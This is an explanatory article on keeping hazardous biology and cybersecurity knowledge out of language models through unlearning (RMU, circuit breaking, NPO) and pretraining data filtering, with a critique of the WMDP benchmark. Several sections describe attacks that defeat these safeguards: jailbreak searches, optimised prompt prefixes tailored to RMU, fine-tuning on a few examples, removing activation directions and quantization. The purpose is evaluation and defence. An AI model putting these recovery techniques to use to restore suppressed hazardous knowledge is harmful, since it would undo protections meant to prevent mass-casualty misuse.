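# Removing hazardous knowledge from AI models by data filtering or unlearning, and what it shows about misuse risk

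## Missing knowledge, trained refusal and the claim being tested

Hazardous knowledge is information or skill that would materially help someone cause mass harm, for example with a biological agent or a cyberattack. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, absorb some of it because they learn from huge collections of text that include virology papers and hacking guides. This could lead to a misuse catastrophe, meaning mass harm that people cause deliberately with the help of an AI system. Developers mostly respond by training their models to refuse dangerous requests. Some researchers would rather keep the knowledge out of the model, or erase it afterwards, so that malicious users can't extract it.

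### How a model gets its knowledge, and three ways to withhold it

The first and largest stage of training is pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text from a very large corpus. Most of its factual knowledge comes from this stage. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller dataset. Developers use it to turn the text predictor into a helpful assistant, and anyone else with access to the model can use it to change the assistant again. Training produces the model's weights, which are a long list of numbers. A company can keep the weights on its own servers and sell access, or publish them as open weights, which anyone may download, run and modify. The developer has no way to recall copies of published weights.

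*Mark, Don't Erase*, a 2026 paper on dual-use knowledge (knowledge that serves both legitimate science and attackers), sorts existing safeguards by what they change. Refusal training changes the model's outputs, unlearning changes its weights, and data filtering changes its training data.

Trained refusal teaches a model to decline harmful requests but leaves the underlying knowledge in the model. Unlearning alters a trained model so that it no longer shows a chosen body of knowledge. The developer usually supplies a forget set of text with the material to remove and a retain set with the material to keep. Data filtering removes selected documents or tokens (words or pieces of words) from the training data before the model learns from them. Some developers of specialised biology models already do this. Evo 2, a model of genomes, was trained without the viruses that infect humans, animals,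 plants and other eukaryotes, and ESM3-open, a model of proteins, was trained without a large set of viral proteins, according to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026). Filtering is harder for general-purpose models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls it effective against some undesired capabilities, but lists high costs, filtering errors and damage to dataset quality as obstacles.

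A harmless example shows how refusal differs from ignorance. Suppose a homework tutor is built on a language model trained to give hints and never final answers. When a pupil asks for the product of 17 and 23, the tutor declines, though the model can do the multiplication. If she poses as a teacher checking an answer key, she may get the answer, 391. Then she asks for the name of her grandmother's first cat. No text in the training corpus mentions the cat, so the model can only guess, however she words the question. The name would become available if she fine-tuned the model on family letters that mention it, or pasted one of them into the chat.

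*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) reports a test in which Yi-34B, an open-weight chat model, refused one biology request and one cybersecurity request. An automated search for a jailbreak (a prompt that gets round a refusal) broke the refusals in fewer than 50 steps. The same search against a version that had undergone unlearning still produced only gibberish after 2,500 steps. Two prompts and one attack method are thin evidence for a general claim. The gibberish is also an odd sign of missing knowledge, since a person who has never studied virology would give a wrong answer in coherent English.

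People hope for a stronger property called capability absence, which means that a model cannot perform a task even under strong efforts to draw the ability out. It isn't obvious that developers need this. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) concedes that, for dual-use information, what matters is which capabilities users can access, even if the model has others. The paper still considers filtering safer because the safeguards developers add after pretraining are not yet robust.

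### Five steps from a low score to a lower risk

Li and colleagues put the case for removal compactly: even a jailbroken model cannot help a malicious user with knowledge that it lacks. That sounds right, and for the homework tutor it plainly is. But getting from there to a lower estimate of the chance of a misuse catastrophe takes a longer argument, which goes like this:

1. A low score on a test of hazardous knowledge shows that the knowledge is missing from the model.
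2. The knowledge stays missing when someone trains the model further.
3. Nobody can supply it in another way, for instance by pasting in documents or connecting a search tool.
4. All of this holds for the released models that matter, which are the capable ones that an attacker would actually choose.
5. Lack of that knowledge was what held would-be attackers back.

The methods seem to differ at the second step. According to the summary in *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026), fine-tuning can rapidly undo unlearning, whereas filtering is more resistant. The third step is already in some doubt, since *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that models with filtered training data could still use hazardous information when it appeared in the prompt.

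Step four is easy to overlook. Researchers who want to compare a filtered model with an unfiltered twin must pretrain both from scratch, so they work with small models. O'Brien and colleagues trained their 6.9-billion-parameter models only until the unfiltered version passed 50% on the biology part of the standard test, and they acknowledge that other open models of that size are better. If an attacker can download a stronger model with the knowledge intact for free, they have no reason to use the weaker one, and filtering it protects nobody.

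The fifth step concerns people more than models, because it depends on uplift, the increase in a person's chance of completing a harmful task that comes from using the AI system. If attackers fail mostly because they lack materials, money or manual skill, keeping facts out of a model's answers has little effect on their chance of success.

The argument needs all five steps to hold, so it is less certain than any single step. Someone who gives each step an 80% chance, assuming that the earlier ones hold, should give the whole argument about 33%. But most of the steps can hold partially. Knowledge that returns only after expensive fine-tuning is still out of reach for people who can't pay for it or don't know how to do it. Removal can therefore be useful even if a step doesn't fully hold, but a low score doesn't prove that a model is safe.

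### The WMDP benchmark

Nearly all the evidence for the first step comes from one test, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP). Li and colleagues released this public set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions in 2024, after spending more than $200,000 developing it. It has 1,273 questions on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Each question has four options, so random guessing scores 25% on average.

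Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions from threat models, which describe the stages of an attack. The biology questions cover topics such as dual-use virology, the history of biological weapons and the engineering of viral vectors, which carry genes into cells in gene therapy. More than three fifths of the cyber questions concern finding weaknesses in software and preparing to exploit them, and only 20 concern reconnaissance. Chemistry plays a smaller role in the research on removal. Li and colleagues used the chemistry questions only for measurement, because they doubted that the benefit of unlearning chemistry would outweigh the harm to the model's general abilities.

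A public test of hazardous knowledge would itself be dangerous, so WMDP measures proxy knowledge, which is harmless but close to the hazardous kind. Its questions ask about precursors, neighbours and components of the dangerous material. The evidence that this proxy tracks hazardous knowledge comes from 122 biology questions that the developers held back as too sensitive. Zephyr-7B, a small open model, scored about the same on the public and private questions, both before and after unlearning. This is a reasonable check on the content of the questions, but it can't validate their format because the private questions are also multiple-choice.

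One advantage of the scoring method is that a habit of refusing in conversation has little chance to interfere. In the original set-up, the test software records whichever of the letters A to D the model gives the highest probability. Refusals were also rare in newer evaluations. In the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b refused 0.6% of the biology questions and 1.7% of the chemistry questions, and the other three models refused none. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) states that higher accuracy on WMDP indicates more of the tested knowledge, not stronger safeguards.

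By this measure, current open models have extensive knowledge of biology and chemistry. GPT-4 scored 82.2% on biology and 64.7% on chemistry in the original paper. In the *Code World Model Preparedness Report*, Llama 4 Maverick scored 86.4% on biology and gpt-oss-120b scored 86.3%. In the *Beam Model Technical Report*, GLM-5.3 had the highest chemistry score, 78.2%. Test conditions differ between these sources, so small gaps aren't meaningful, but anyone can now download models that match or beat the GPT-4 of 2024 on these questions.

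Li and colleagues write that a model with a high score isn't necessarily unsafe, because it may be unable to combine the facts into the sequence of steps that a weapon requires. They also write that a model with a low score likely lacks the knowledge needed to help with malicious use. This second claim is the first step of the argument, and it is a strong conclusion to draw from a multiple-choice test.

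WMDP does not test much of what an attacker needs. It has no end-to-end tasks, so it does not measure whether a model can plan a project, guide a nervous beginner through a failing experiment, or give useful help when someone needs it. O'Brien and colleagues add that real biological risk may also depend on reasoning about images and using software tools. Some questions cover practical matters such as laboratory troubleshooting, but a model can pick the right option without having the skill. The benchmark is also static, while threats change. Its developers warn that relying on WMDP alone could create a false sense of safety after unlearning.

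They also answer a common objection, which is that equipment and materials are the true bottleneck in making a biological weapon and that a test of knowledge therefore measures the wrong thing. Their reply is that laboratory automation and outsourcing may loosen those bottlenecks, that some knowledge helps people get round them, and that knowledge of worse agents raises the expected damage even if the bottlenecks stay. I̶t̶

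 is a fair defence of testing for knowledge, though it does not establish the fifth step.

### Why the scores mislead

Test-taking skill can raise scores on multiple-choice tests because the people who write them leave clues to the right answers. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the biology part of WMDP. They then gave three language models the four options without the question. The models scored 54.67%, 51.38% and 50.12%, about twice the 25% expected by chance. All three picked the right option on 405 of the 1,273 questions, whereas independent random guessing would produce about 20 such cases.

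A model can therefore know very little and still score far above 25%. One model trained on filtered data correctly answered 49.14% of those 405 guessable questions and 34.68% of the rest.

O'Brien and colleagues made two corrected versions. The first drops the 405 guessable questions and keeps the other 868. The second changes the procedure. The model never sees the options side by side; the software presents the question with one answer at a time and records how probable the model finds that answer. Long answers are less probable simply because they contain more words, so the score corrects for length:

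score(answer) = log P(answer | question) ÷ length of answer

The answer with the highest score counts as the model's choice. This can't work for questions with options such as "all of the above", and removing 197 unsuitable questions leaves 1,076. The corrections lower the scores of ordinary open models a good deal, as these percentages from O'Brien and colleagues show:

| Model | All 1,273 questions | 405 guessable questions | Other 868 questions | 1,076 questions, answers scored separately |
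|---|---|---|---|---|
| Their own unfiltered model | 52.8 | 73.3 | 43.2 | 36.3 |
| Gemma-3 4B Instruct | 63.9 | 85.7 | 53.7 | 38.1 |
| Tulu-3 8B | 69.6 | 87.2 | 61.4 | 49.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72.4 | 89.1 | 64.6 | 46.3 |

The corrected versions can make a model look more ignorant than it is. Some of the 405 questions have one true statement among four options, and a model that knows virology could spot it without reading the question. Dropping these questions removes some evidence of real knowledge along with the guesswork. Scoring answers separately also makes the test harder, because the model cannot compare the options. If Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scores lower this way, that surely doesn't mean it knows less biology. A score near 25% on the 1,076 questions is therefore weaker evidence of ignorance than it seems, and it counts for more when the score on the 868 questions is also low.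 Blind guessing on those 868 would score between about 22% and 28% nineteen times in twenty.

The cyber part has similar problems, though there is less evidence for them. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) looked at 28 cyber questions after an attack meant to restore knowledge that unlearning had suppressed. On the 21 questions where the attack raised accuracy, the correct answer was the longest option 52% of the time, compared with 14% on the other seven. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that some of the accuracy gain may come from the model regaining its skill at guessing rather than the suppressed knowledge.

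The text that researchers remove also doesn't always match the questions. *SHRED* (2026) checked whether any longer keyword from each correct answer appeared anywhere in the forget set published with WMDP. One did for 92.9% of the biology questions but only 46.1% of the cyber questions, and many of the matches were coincidental. A model could lose everything in the cyber forget set and still answer many of the questions from general computing knowledge. A middling cyber score after removal may therefore reflect the choice of forget set more than whether the method erased what it targeted.

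## Tests of models that were made to unlearn

Developers can use unlearning to try to remove hazardous knowledge from a finished model without repeating pretraining. The model then scores close to chance on the WMDP benchmark, but it may still have the knowledge and only have stopped using it. Since 2024, several groups have tested this by attacking unlearned models, and they have usually recovered most of the knowledge.

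### Representation misdirection

The best-known method is representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU). Li and colleagues introduced it alongside WMDP, and an earlier version of their paper calls it CUT. As a language model processes text, each of its layers turns every token into a list of numbers, the token's activations, which the next layer takes as input. RMU scrambles these activations when the text concerns a hazardous subject and tries to leave them alone otherwise. It works like this:

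1. The developer makes two copies of the model and freezes one as a reference. They also pick a layer and a random direction, which stays the same throughout training.
2. The trainable copy processes a passage from the forget set. The forget loss measures how far its activations at the chosen layer are from a target point along the random direction.
3. Both copies process a passage from the retain set. The retain loss measures how far the activations of the trainable copy have moved from those of the frozen one.
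4. Training adjusts a few layers to reduce the two losses together, then repeats the process with new passages.

Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, give the combined loss, which in simplified notation is:

loss = average of ‖M(t) − c·u‖² over forget tokens + α × average of ‖M(t) − M₀(t)‖² over retain tokens

Here M(t) and M₀(t) are the activations of the trainable and frozen copies of the model for token t, and u is the random direction. The number c sets how far the target is from zero, and α sets how much weight the developer gives to preserving everything else.

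Suppose a layer had only two activations per token and the target c·u was (6, 8). A forget-set token with activations (1, 2) would add (1 − 6)² + (2 − 8)² = 61 to the forget loss. A retain-set token whose activations had changed from (3, 1) to (3, 2) would add 1 to the retain loss. Training moves the forget-set token's activations towards (6, 8) and the retain-set token's activations back to (3, 1). If this succeeds, all hazardous tokens have similar activations when they reach the later layers, so those layers have little information from which to produce an answer.

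CUT has a less arbitrary target. Li and colleagues told the model in one prompt that it was a novice at some topic and in another that it was an expert, then subtracted the expert activations from the novice ones. Training shifts the activations on forget-set text in the resulting direction. The retain loss works as in RMU.

The forget set contained biology papers and cybersecurity material from the code-sharing site GitHub, and the retain set was Wikipedia text. Li and colleagues kept the WMDP questions out of training, so the method had to generalise from the forget set to the test. The table gives their results in per cent. MMLU is a broad multiple-choice test of academic subjects, where random guessing also scores 25%.

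| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cyber | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, original | 65.5 | 42.9 | 58.5 |
| Zephyr-7B after CUT | 29.3 | 24.9 | 57.0 |
| Yi-34B, original | 76.3 | 45.8 | 72.9 |
| Yi-34B after CUT | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.0 |

RMU does about as well. The published RMU version of Zephyr-7B scored 29.9% on biology and 57.1% on MMLU in tests by Łucki and colleagues. Three older unlearning methods did much worse in the comparison by Li and colleagues. None brought Zephyr-7B below 45% on biology, and all reduced its general ability more than RMU did.

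CUT preserved performance on college biology and college computer science, but scores dropped sharply on the virology and computer security parts of MMLU, which are closer to the targeted knowledge. That is a real loss for medical students and people who defend computer networks. Li and colleagues suggest offering the original model to vetted users and the unlearned one to everyone else.

The researchers also checked whether the knowledge could still be recovered from the model's activations. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts the right answer from the activations, on half of the questions and tested it on the other half. It did only slightly better than chance, so they concluded that CUT had not merely masked the information. But they acknowledged that CUT does not stop people from retraining an open model to restore the knowledge.

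### Circuit breaking and latent adversarial training

Circuit breaking, also called representation rerouting, which Zou and colleagues introduced in 2024, also works on activations. Training rotates the activations that unwanted content produces until they are at right angles to their original direction, so later layers no longer receive the signal they need to continue producing that content. Unlike RMU, the method has no fixed target, so the activations can end up in any direction at right angles to the original. Developers have used it to make models resist jailbreaks and to make them unlearn.

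Latent adversarial training prepares a model for attacks that nobody has thought of yet. An algorithm searches for a change to the model's activations that brings out the unwanted behaviour, training adjusts the weights so that the model behaves well despite the change, and the two steps repeat. Prompts affect a model's output through its activations, so a model that withstands direct changes to them should also withstand many prompts that were not used in training. Developers can add this to another method, such as RMU.

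### Recovery from ten unrelated examples

Łucki and colleagues attacked the RMU version of Zephyr-7B together with two versions that they made themselves. For one they used negative preference optimization (NPO), an unlearning method that lowers the probability of unwanted answers. The other was a control with ordinary refusal training, in which the model learned to prefer a refusal to the correct answer on questions about hazardous biology. The original model scored 64.4% on WMDP biology. The other scores, in per cent, were:

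| Attack | RMU | NPO | Refusal training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.9 | 29.5 | 27.9 |
| Fine-tuning on 10 retain-set examples | 61.6 | 52.7 | 57.0 |
| Fine-tuning on 5 forget-set examples | 62.4 | 47.4 | 57.3 |
| Removing one direction per layer from the activations | 64.7 | 45.1 | 50.7 |
| Adding an optimised prefix to the prompt | 53.9 | 46.0 | 49.0 |

In the first row, the model with refusal training has the lowest score of the three, which weakens the claim that a low score shows missing knowledge. The scoring method usually keeps refusals from affecting the score, but this model's refusal training used questions in the same format as the test and trained it directly against the correct answers.

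After fine-tuning on ten examples from the retain set, the RMU model answered about 400 more of the 1,273 questions correctly. The retain set covers general biology and by definition doesn't overlap with the forget set, so ten passages from it can't have taught the model 400 answers about virology and biological weapons. The answers must already have been in the weights, and fine-tuning only disabled whatever was blocking them.

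Some of those 400 answers may come from restored test-taking skill, since models can score about 50% on this test without seeing the questions. But that skill also contributed to the original score of 64.4%, and the best attacks restored nearly all of that score. They probably could not have done so if the model had lost the knowledge behind the rest of the score.

Removing a direction from the activations didn't change the weights. Łucki and colleagues found the directions by comparing the unlearned model with the original, which an attacker may not have, though they also describe a way to find them without the original. A single direction per layer can hold very little new information, so this result, like the fine-tuning result, suggests that the knowledge was still in the model.

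Hidden knowledge is easier to recover than erased knowledge. An attacker who wants to restore erased knowledge must find the hazardous texts, understand which ones matter, and train the model on enough of them. Training this RMU model on a few harmless passages was enough to recover its hidden knowledge.

The experiments also explain why the unlearned Yi-34B produced gibberish when Li and colleagues tried to jailbreak it. According to Łucki and colleagues, RMU is very sensitive to keywords, and once a hazardous concept appears, it distorts the activations for the rest of the prompt. The standard automated search for jailbreaks works poorly with this noise. When Łucki and colleagues adapted the search to find a prefix that keeps the model from detecting the topic, accuracy rose to 53.9%. They optimised the prefix on only six questions, but it worked across the benchmark. The original search,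 which ran for 2,500 steps, therefore failed largely because the search method was weak.

A model can recover its test score without becoming a useful assistant. With some of the prefixes, the RMU model held a normal conversation again, but its answers were often wrong and overconfident. Most of these attacks require access to the weights, whereas RMU was intended for models that stay on a company's servers. A customer who can only send prompts can't fine-tune the model, but could paste in a prefix that someone else had found.

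NPO resisted the small attacks better than RMU, but it lowered the MMLU score more, from 58.1% to 52.1%. Fine-tuning on 1,000 retain-set examples fully restored the biology score in all three versions.

### Retraining on some facts and testing on others

Anyone who fine-tunes a model on biology and then tests it on biology has to worry about overlap between the two. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a test to rule this out. They start from a strict definition of removal. Suppose that a model should forget whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. If history had gone differently and the answer were 1949, a model that had truly lost the fact would end up with weights that don't differ in any predictable way. In symbols,

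I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where θ stands for the original weights, U(θ) for the weights after unlearning, Y for the correct answer, and I for mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Zero means that not even a perfect analyst could work out the answer from the weights.

Nobody can calculate how much information remains in a real model's weights after unlearning, so Deeb and Roger estimate it with an attack. They collect facts chosen so that knowing some of them doesn't help anyone guess the rest. They make the model unlearn all of them, retrain it on four fifths, and test it on the remaining fifth. Correct answers on that fifth can't come from the retraining, so they show what was still in the weights.

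They ran this mostly on Llama 3 8B, with 628 facts for retraining and 157 for testing. The facts came from four sources: dates of major twentieth-century events, groups of MMLU subjects, a version of WMDP without questions that share information, and invented birthdays that they first taught the model. The unlearning methods were RMU, gradient difference (which reverses ordinary training on the forget set while continuing it on the retain set), and training on incorrect answers. They set the strength of each method so that accuracy on the retained material fell by at most 5%.

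Their measure is the recovery rate:

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining ÷ accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

For facts the model learned in pretraining, the rate was at least 88% for every method. The original model got the same retraining, so practice with the question format can't explain the result. Tricks such as picking the longest option also work less well on questions about dates than on WMDP questions.

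The 88% recovery rate overstates how much knowledge survived, because a model that guesses at random gets about a quarter of four-option questions right. If the original model scored 70%, a recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of about 62% for the unlearned model. It would still have kept about 81% of the original's margin above chance.

High accuracy after retraining shows that the information was still in the model, but low accuracy could mean either that the information was gone or that the attack was too weak, especially if the developer had designed the model to resist fine-tuning. Deeb and Roger therefore say only that the amount of information left is "probably" low when accuracy stays near chance.

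The results for the invented birthdays differed from those for the other facts. This suggests that testing an unlearning method on information taught by fine-tuning can make it look more robust than it is on information from pretraining. Hazardous knowledge comes mainly from pretraining, so a method that removes facts about made-up people may still fail to remove knowledge of virology.

### Eight methods under tampering

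These experiments covered a few early methods. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) made a much broader comparison in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*. They applied eight unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open chat model, and saved eight snapshots per method at different points in training. Adding one published model brought the total to 65. They tested each model against five attacks that change only the prompt and six that tamper with the model's activations or weights.

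The table shows WMDP biology scores, in per cent, for the best snapshot of each selected method. The last column gives conversational quality on MT-Bench, rescaled to a maximum of 1.

| Method | No attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 70 | 75 | 71 | 0.78 |
| RMU | 26 | 34 | 57 | 0.68 |
| RMU with latent adversarial training | 32 | 39 | 64 | 0.71 |
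| Circuit breaking | 26 | 28 | 66 | 0.76 |
| Erasure of Language Memory | 24 | 38 | 71 | 0.76 |
| Tamper Attack Resistance | 28 | 29 | 36 | 0.12 |

Circuit breaking best balanced forgetting with general ability. Prompt attacks raised its score by only two percentage points, but tampering raised it by 40 points. RMU's score rose by about as much with latent adversarial training as without it, so the training gave no visible extra protection. Che and colleagues report that fine-tuning can undo the best methods within 16 steps. A step is one update of the weights on a small batch of text, and pretraining takes a vast number of them.

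Only the model trained with Tamper Attack Resistance still scored anywhere near chance after tampering, and it could barely hold a conversation. Gradient difference damaged fluency just as badly, yet tampering brought that model's biology score back to 67%. Tamper Attack Resistance therefore probably added some resistance beyond the effect of damaging the model, but no developer would accept a model that damaged.

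These figures measure tamper resistance, the amount of modification a safeguard withstands. They are less direct evidence that the knowledge was hidden. The strongest fine-tuning attacks used biology papers, including some from the forget set. The models may therefore have learned a little from the papers themselves, though 16 fine-tuning steps leave little time to learn a field.

For a model that stays on a company's servers, the prompt column is more relevant, and its results look far better. They may be too optimistic, because these were standard attacks. The prefix that Łucki and colleagues tailored to RMU worked much better on Zephyr-7B than any of the five prompt attacks did on Llama. Che and colleagues found that fine-tuning attacks recovered more knowledge than the best prompt attack did. They propose that evaluators could therefore use fine-tuning attacks as a cautious estimate of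 what a future jailbreak might achieve, even for a model whose weights never leave the company.

### A near-chance score with unchanged weights

These recovery experiments are old by the standards of the field, and most used models with seven or eight billion parameters. Newer methods preserve general ability better, but some are not designed to remove any knowledge.

*Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (Turani, Parraga and colleagues, 2026) leaves the model's weights unchanged. The method sorts the forget set into clusters by topic and stores an average activation direction for each. A small separate language model checks whether a user's query resembles any of the clusters. If it does, the system rotates the main model's activations away from the stored direction; otherwise, the main model runs as usual.

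Turani and colleagues' method lowered Zephyr-7B's WMDP cyber score from 43.10% to 26.47%, while its MMLU score fell only from 58.90% to 58.05%. RMU did slightly worse on both, with 28.20% and 57.50%. But Turani and colleagues' method doesn't change the model's weights. They acknowledge that the content stays in the parameters and that anyone who deletes the stored directions gets the original model back. They intend the method for models on a company's servers, where outsiders can't delete the directions.

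This is the clearest evidence that a near-chance score doesn't show that knowledge was removed. The method didn't change the model's weights, so no attack is needed to show that the knowledge was still there. Evaluators who saw only the WMDP and MMLU scores would have no way to tell, and would rank this system above RMU.

A more elaborate test of behaviour has the same problem. Turani and colleagues also used TOFU, a benchmark in which researchers teach a model about fictional authors and then make it forget some of them. They then compare the model statistically with one that never saw the authors it was meant to forget. For the one-billion and three-billion-parameter models, the difference was not significant when the task was to forget 1% of the material, but it was significant at 5%. So, at least on the smaller task, a model can contain everything about those authors and still pass as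 one that never learned about them.

TOFU also uses fine-tuning to teach models facts about fictional authors, and Deeb and Roger found that tests can overstate how well an unlearning method works when the knowledge was taught this way. Good results on TOFU are therefore weak evidence that a method removes hazardous knowledge learned in pretraining.

Researchers disagree about whether such a system counts as unlearning. Łucki and colleagues had already rejected an earlier method that detects forbidden topics and corrupts the prompt, because they considered it a safety filter with a disguised refusal. In response, Turani and colleagues kept their detector but replaced the rotation with an instruction to refuse. The model still gave the forgotten answers a high probability, whereas the rotation lowered it. That difference matters when a customer tries to coax out the answer, but not when someone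 has the weights.

*Hallucination-Guided Unlearning* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes another method, which dampens selected neurons while leaving the underlying weights frozen. The researchers acknowledge that the model may also hold the same knowledge elsewhere.

Turani and colleagues point out a further weakness of methods that do edit the weights. Quantization, which rounds a model's weights so that it runs on cheaper hardware, can partly restore what unlearning suppressed. Many people quantize open models simply to save memory. Rounding adds no new text, so any knowledge that returns must have still been in the weights after unlearning.

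### Distilling the unlearned model into a new one

The best response to these failures tries to make use of the fact that unlearning only suppresses knowledge. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, a 2025 paper, uses distillation to train a new model (the student) to reproduce the outputs of a model that has undergone unlearning (the teacher).

A student model distilled from an unlearned teacher starts from random weights and is trained only on the teacher's outputs. Knowledge that remains in the teacher's weights but no longer affects its outputs has no obvious way to reach the student. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) reports that such students resist relearning attacks significantly better than the teacher does.

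The drawback is cost, because the developer has to train a model from scratch. The paper therefore also tests a cheaper compromise with three steps:

1. Unlearn: apply a standard unlearning method to get a teacher that no longer shows the knowledge.
2. Noise: copy the teacher and damage the copy by mixing random noise into its weights.
3. Distill: repair the damaged copy by training it to match the teacher's outputs.

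The noise is meant to destroy the hidden knowledge along with much else, and the repair restores only what still appears in the teacher's outputs. In the experiments, training stopped when the copy reached 95% of the teacher's performance on the retained material, or after one full pass through the pretraining data. Mixing in more noise consistently made the unlearning more robust. A developer can therefore use more computing to get more robust unlearning, up to the amount needed to train a fresh student.

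Distillation has limits even where it works. The student can learn any hazardous knowledge that remains in the teacher's outputs, so a teacher that unlearned badly will pass some of it on. A lightly damaged copy may also keep some of the hidden knowledge in its weights. And no form of distillation stops an attacker who has the hazardous texts from training the student on them.

Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) distilled a student model from a small teacher whose developers had built safety into its pretraining. They report in *Can Native Safety Travel?* that this also makes unlearning more robust, but their main experiments concern compliance with harmful requests. Further fine-tuning raised the success rate of attacks on their 1.7-billion-parameter student by 5.00 percentage points, compared with 11.58 for a model with ordinary safety training. A model that still refuses harmful requests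 after fine-tuning may retain all of its hazardous knowledge.

If the student needs a full pass through the pretraining data, the developer loses most of the savings from unlearning and could have filtered the data and pretrained again instead. Distillation may still have one advantage over filtering, because the student learns to match the teacher's predictions rather than the text itself. A hazardous document that a filter would have missed should therefore do less damage.

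## Models trained with and without hazardous text

The main problem with unlearning is that it may suppress hazardous knowledge without removing it. Data filtering, if it works, avoids this problem because the model never learns the knowledge. The most direct way to measure the effect of filtering is to pretrain two models that differ only in their data and give them the same tests.

Twin models share every setting except the data, so researchers can attribute differences between them to the filter, as O'Brien and colleagues conclude about their own models. Comparing a filtered model with another company's model of the same size would show much less, because the two would also differ in design, length of training and thousands of choices about ordinary text, any of which could explain a gap in biology scores.

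The filtered and unfiltered models still need to be trained on the same amount of text. O'Brien and colleagues trained the filtered models for slightly more than one pass through the remaining data, so that they too reached 550 billion tokens. The comparison is therefore between hazardous text and the text that replaced it, and the choice of replacement can affect the result. For instance, the filtered model should lose less of its ordinary biology knowledge if the replacement includes more harmless biology text.

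This design is expensive. Each run by O'Brien and colleagues would occupy 128 high-end chips for about five days, and a $476,000 computing contract covered all their pretraining runs. They report one model for each filter setting. Two models trained on identical data can score slightly differently by chance, so a gap of a point or two between single runs is weak evidence of a real difference.

### A blocklist and a classifier

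The filter in *Deep Ignorance* has two stages:

1. The blocklist is a list of 6,178 scientific terms. Llama 3.3 70B, an open language model, extracted candidates from 15,231 papers in the WMDP biology forget set and then checked whether each was relevant to biological risk. A document with fewer than two of these terms stays in the training data.
2. The classifier is a small text model that the researchers trained on 198,184 labelled documents. It reads the documents that the blocklist flagged and estimates the probability that each contains proxy knowledge. The filter removes a document if the estimate exceeds about 1%.

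The "strong filter" skips the second-stage classifier and removes every document the blocklist flags. It removed 8.42% of the roughly 410 million pretraining documents (about 35 million) and 9.36% of the documents in a final training stage of 50 billion tokens, which had a larger share of scientific text. The "weak filter" is identical for the first 500 billion tokens and differs only in the final stage, where it uses the classifier and removed 4.96% of documents.

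Most of what the blocklist removed was probably harmless. Its terms include "inactivated vaccine", "immunodeficient mice" and "microcephaly", which are common in ordinary medical writing. Llama 3.3 70B labelled about 75,000 web documents that the blocklist had flagged, and classified only 11% of them as containing proxy knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues also trained a model on data filtered with a much more lenient classifier, which removed a document only if the estimate exceeded 50%. This filter removed 0.94% of the pretraining documents, about a ninth of what the blocklist alone removed.

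Running both filtering stages on all the data, including building the blocklist and training the classifier, took 0.83% as much computing as training the model. The strong filter takes even less because it only looks up words. The added computing is trivial for a developer who is about to pretrain a model, but filtering doesn't change models that already exist.

### Scores before any attempt at recovery

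The table shows O'Brien and colleagues' results as percentages. The two WMDP columns give scores on their corrected versions of the biology test. The last column averages scores on MMLU and three tests of everyday reasoning and reading.

| Filter | WMDP biology, 868 questions | WMDP biology, 1,076 questions | MMLU | Four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.97 | 36.34 | 44.92 | 56.05 |
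| Strong | 35.37 | 24.44 | 43.21 | 55.53 |
| Weak | 33.99 | 26.77 | 44.82 | 57.88 |
| Both stages throughout | 35.25 | 25.74 | 43.91 | 57.37 |

On the 1,076 questions, all three filtered models score within the range expected from blind guessing. On the 868 questions, they score 34% or 35%, which is too high to be guessing. The first result suggests that the knowledge is gone, but the second suggests that the filtered models keep about half of the unfiltered model's advantage over chance.

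The leftover score might reflect real knowledge, since the filtered models still learned general biology, which could be enough to rule out an implausible answer. It might also reflect test-taking skill that still helps after the most guessable questions are removed. A failed experiment supports the test-taking explanation. O'Brien and colleagues had another language model rewrite the forget-set papers with false information, then mixed the result into the final stage of training to try to reduce a filtered model's knowledge further. On several of their tests, its score tended to rise instead. False biology can't teach true facts, so they suspect that the vocabulary alone made the model better at exploiting clues in the questions.

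The researchers also tested whether the filtered model scored lower only because it had less practice with multiple-choice questions. They trained the unfiltered model and the weakly filtered one on almost 99,000 extra multiple-choice questions, after removing any with blocked terms. Both models' scores on the 868 questions rose by about two points, and the gap between them stayed at around ten points, so lack of practice can't explain it.

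A more awkward problem is that the filter and the test share a source. The blocklist came from papers in the WMDP forget set, which includes the papers used to write the WMDP questions. The filter was therefore unusually well suited to removing the knowledge this test measures. A developer who wants to remove real hazardous knowledge has no such collection unless experts assemble one, and the experiment can't show how well a filter would work when the knowledge to be removed is less clearly defined.

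Filtering appears to do little damage to the models' other abilities. MMLU scores fell by 1.7 points with the strong filter and by 0.1 with the weak one. O'Brien and colleagues measured harmless biology knowledge with the high-school and college biology parts of MMLU, and they describe the effects on their general tests, including this one, as minor. But they left virology and medical genetics out of the biology measure because those subjects overlap too much with WMDP. A legitimate user would be most likely to notice a loss in those two subjects, and the general scores can't rule one out.

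Small gains are as doubtful as small losses. On LAMBADA, a test in which the model guesses the last word of a passage, the weak filter appears to raise accuracy from 47% to 54%. Removing papers about viruses is unlikely to make a model seven points better at finishing stories. In another comparison in the same paper, what seems to be the same unfiltered model scores 52%, and measured against that score the gain would be only two points.

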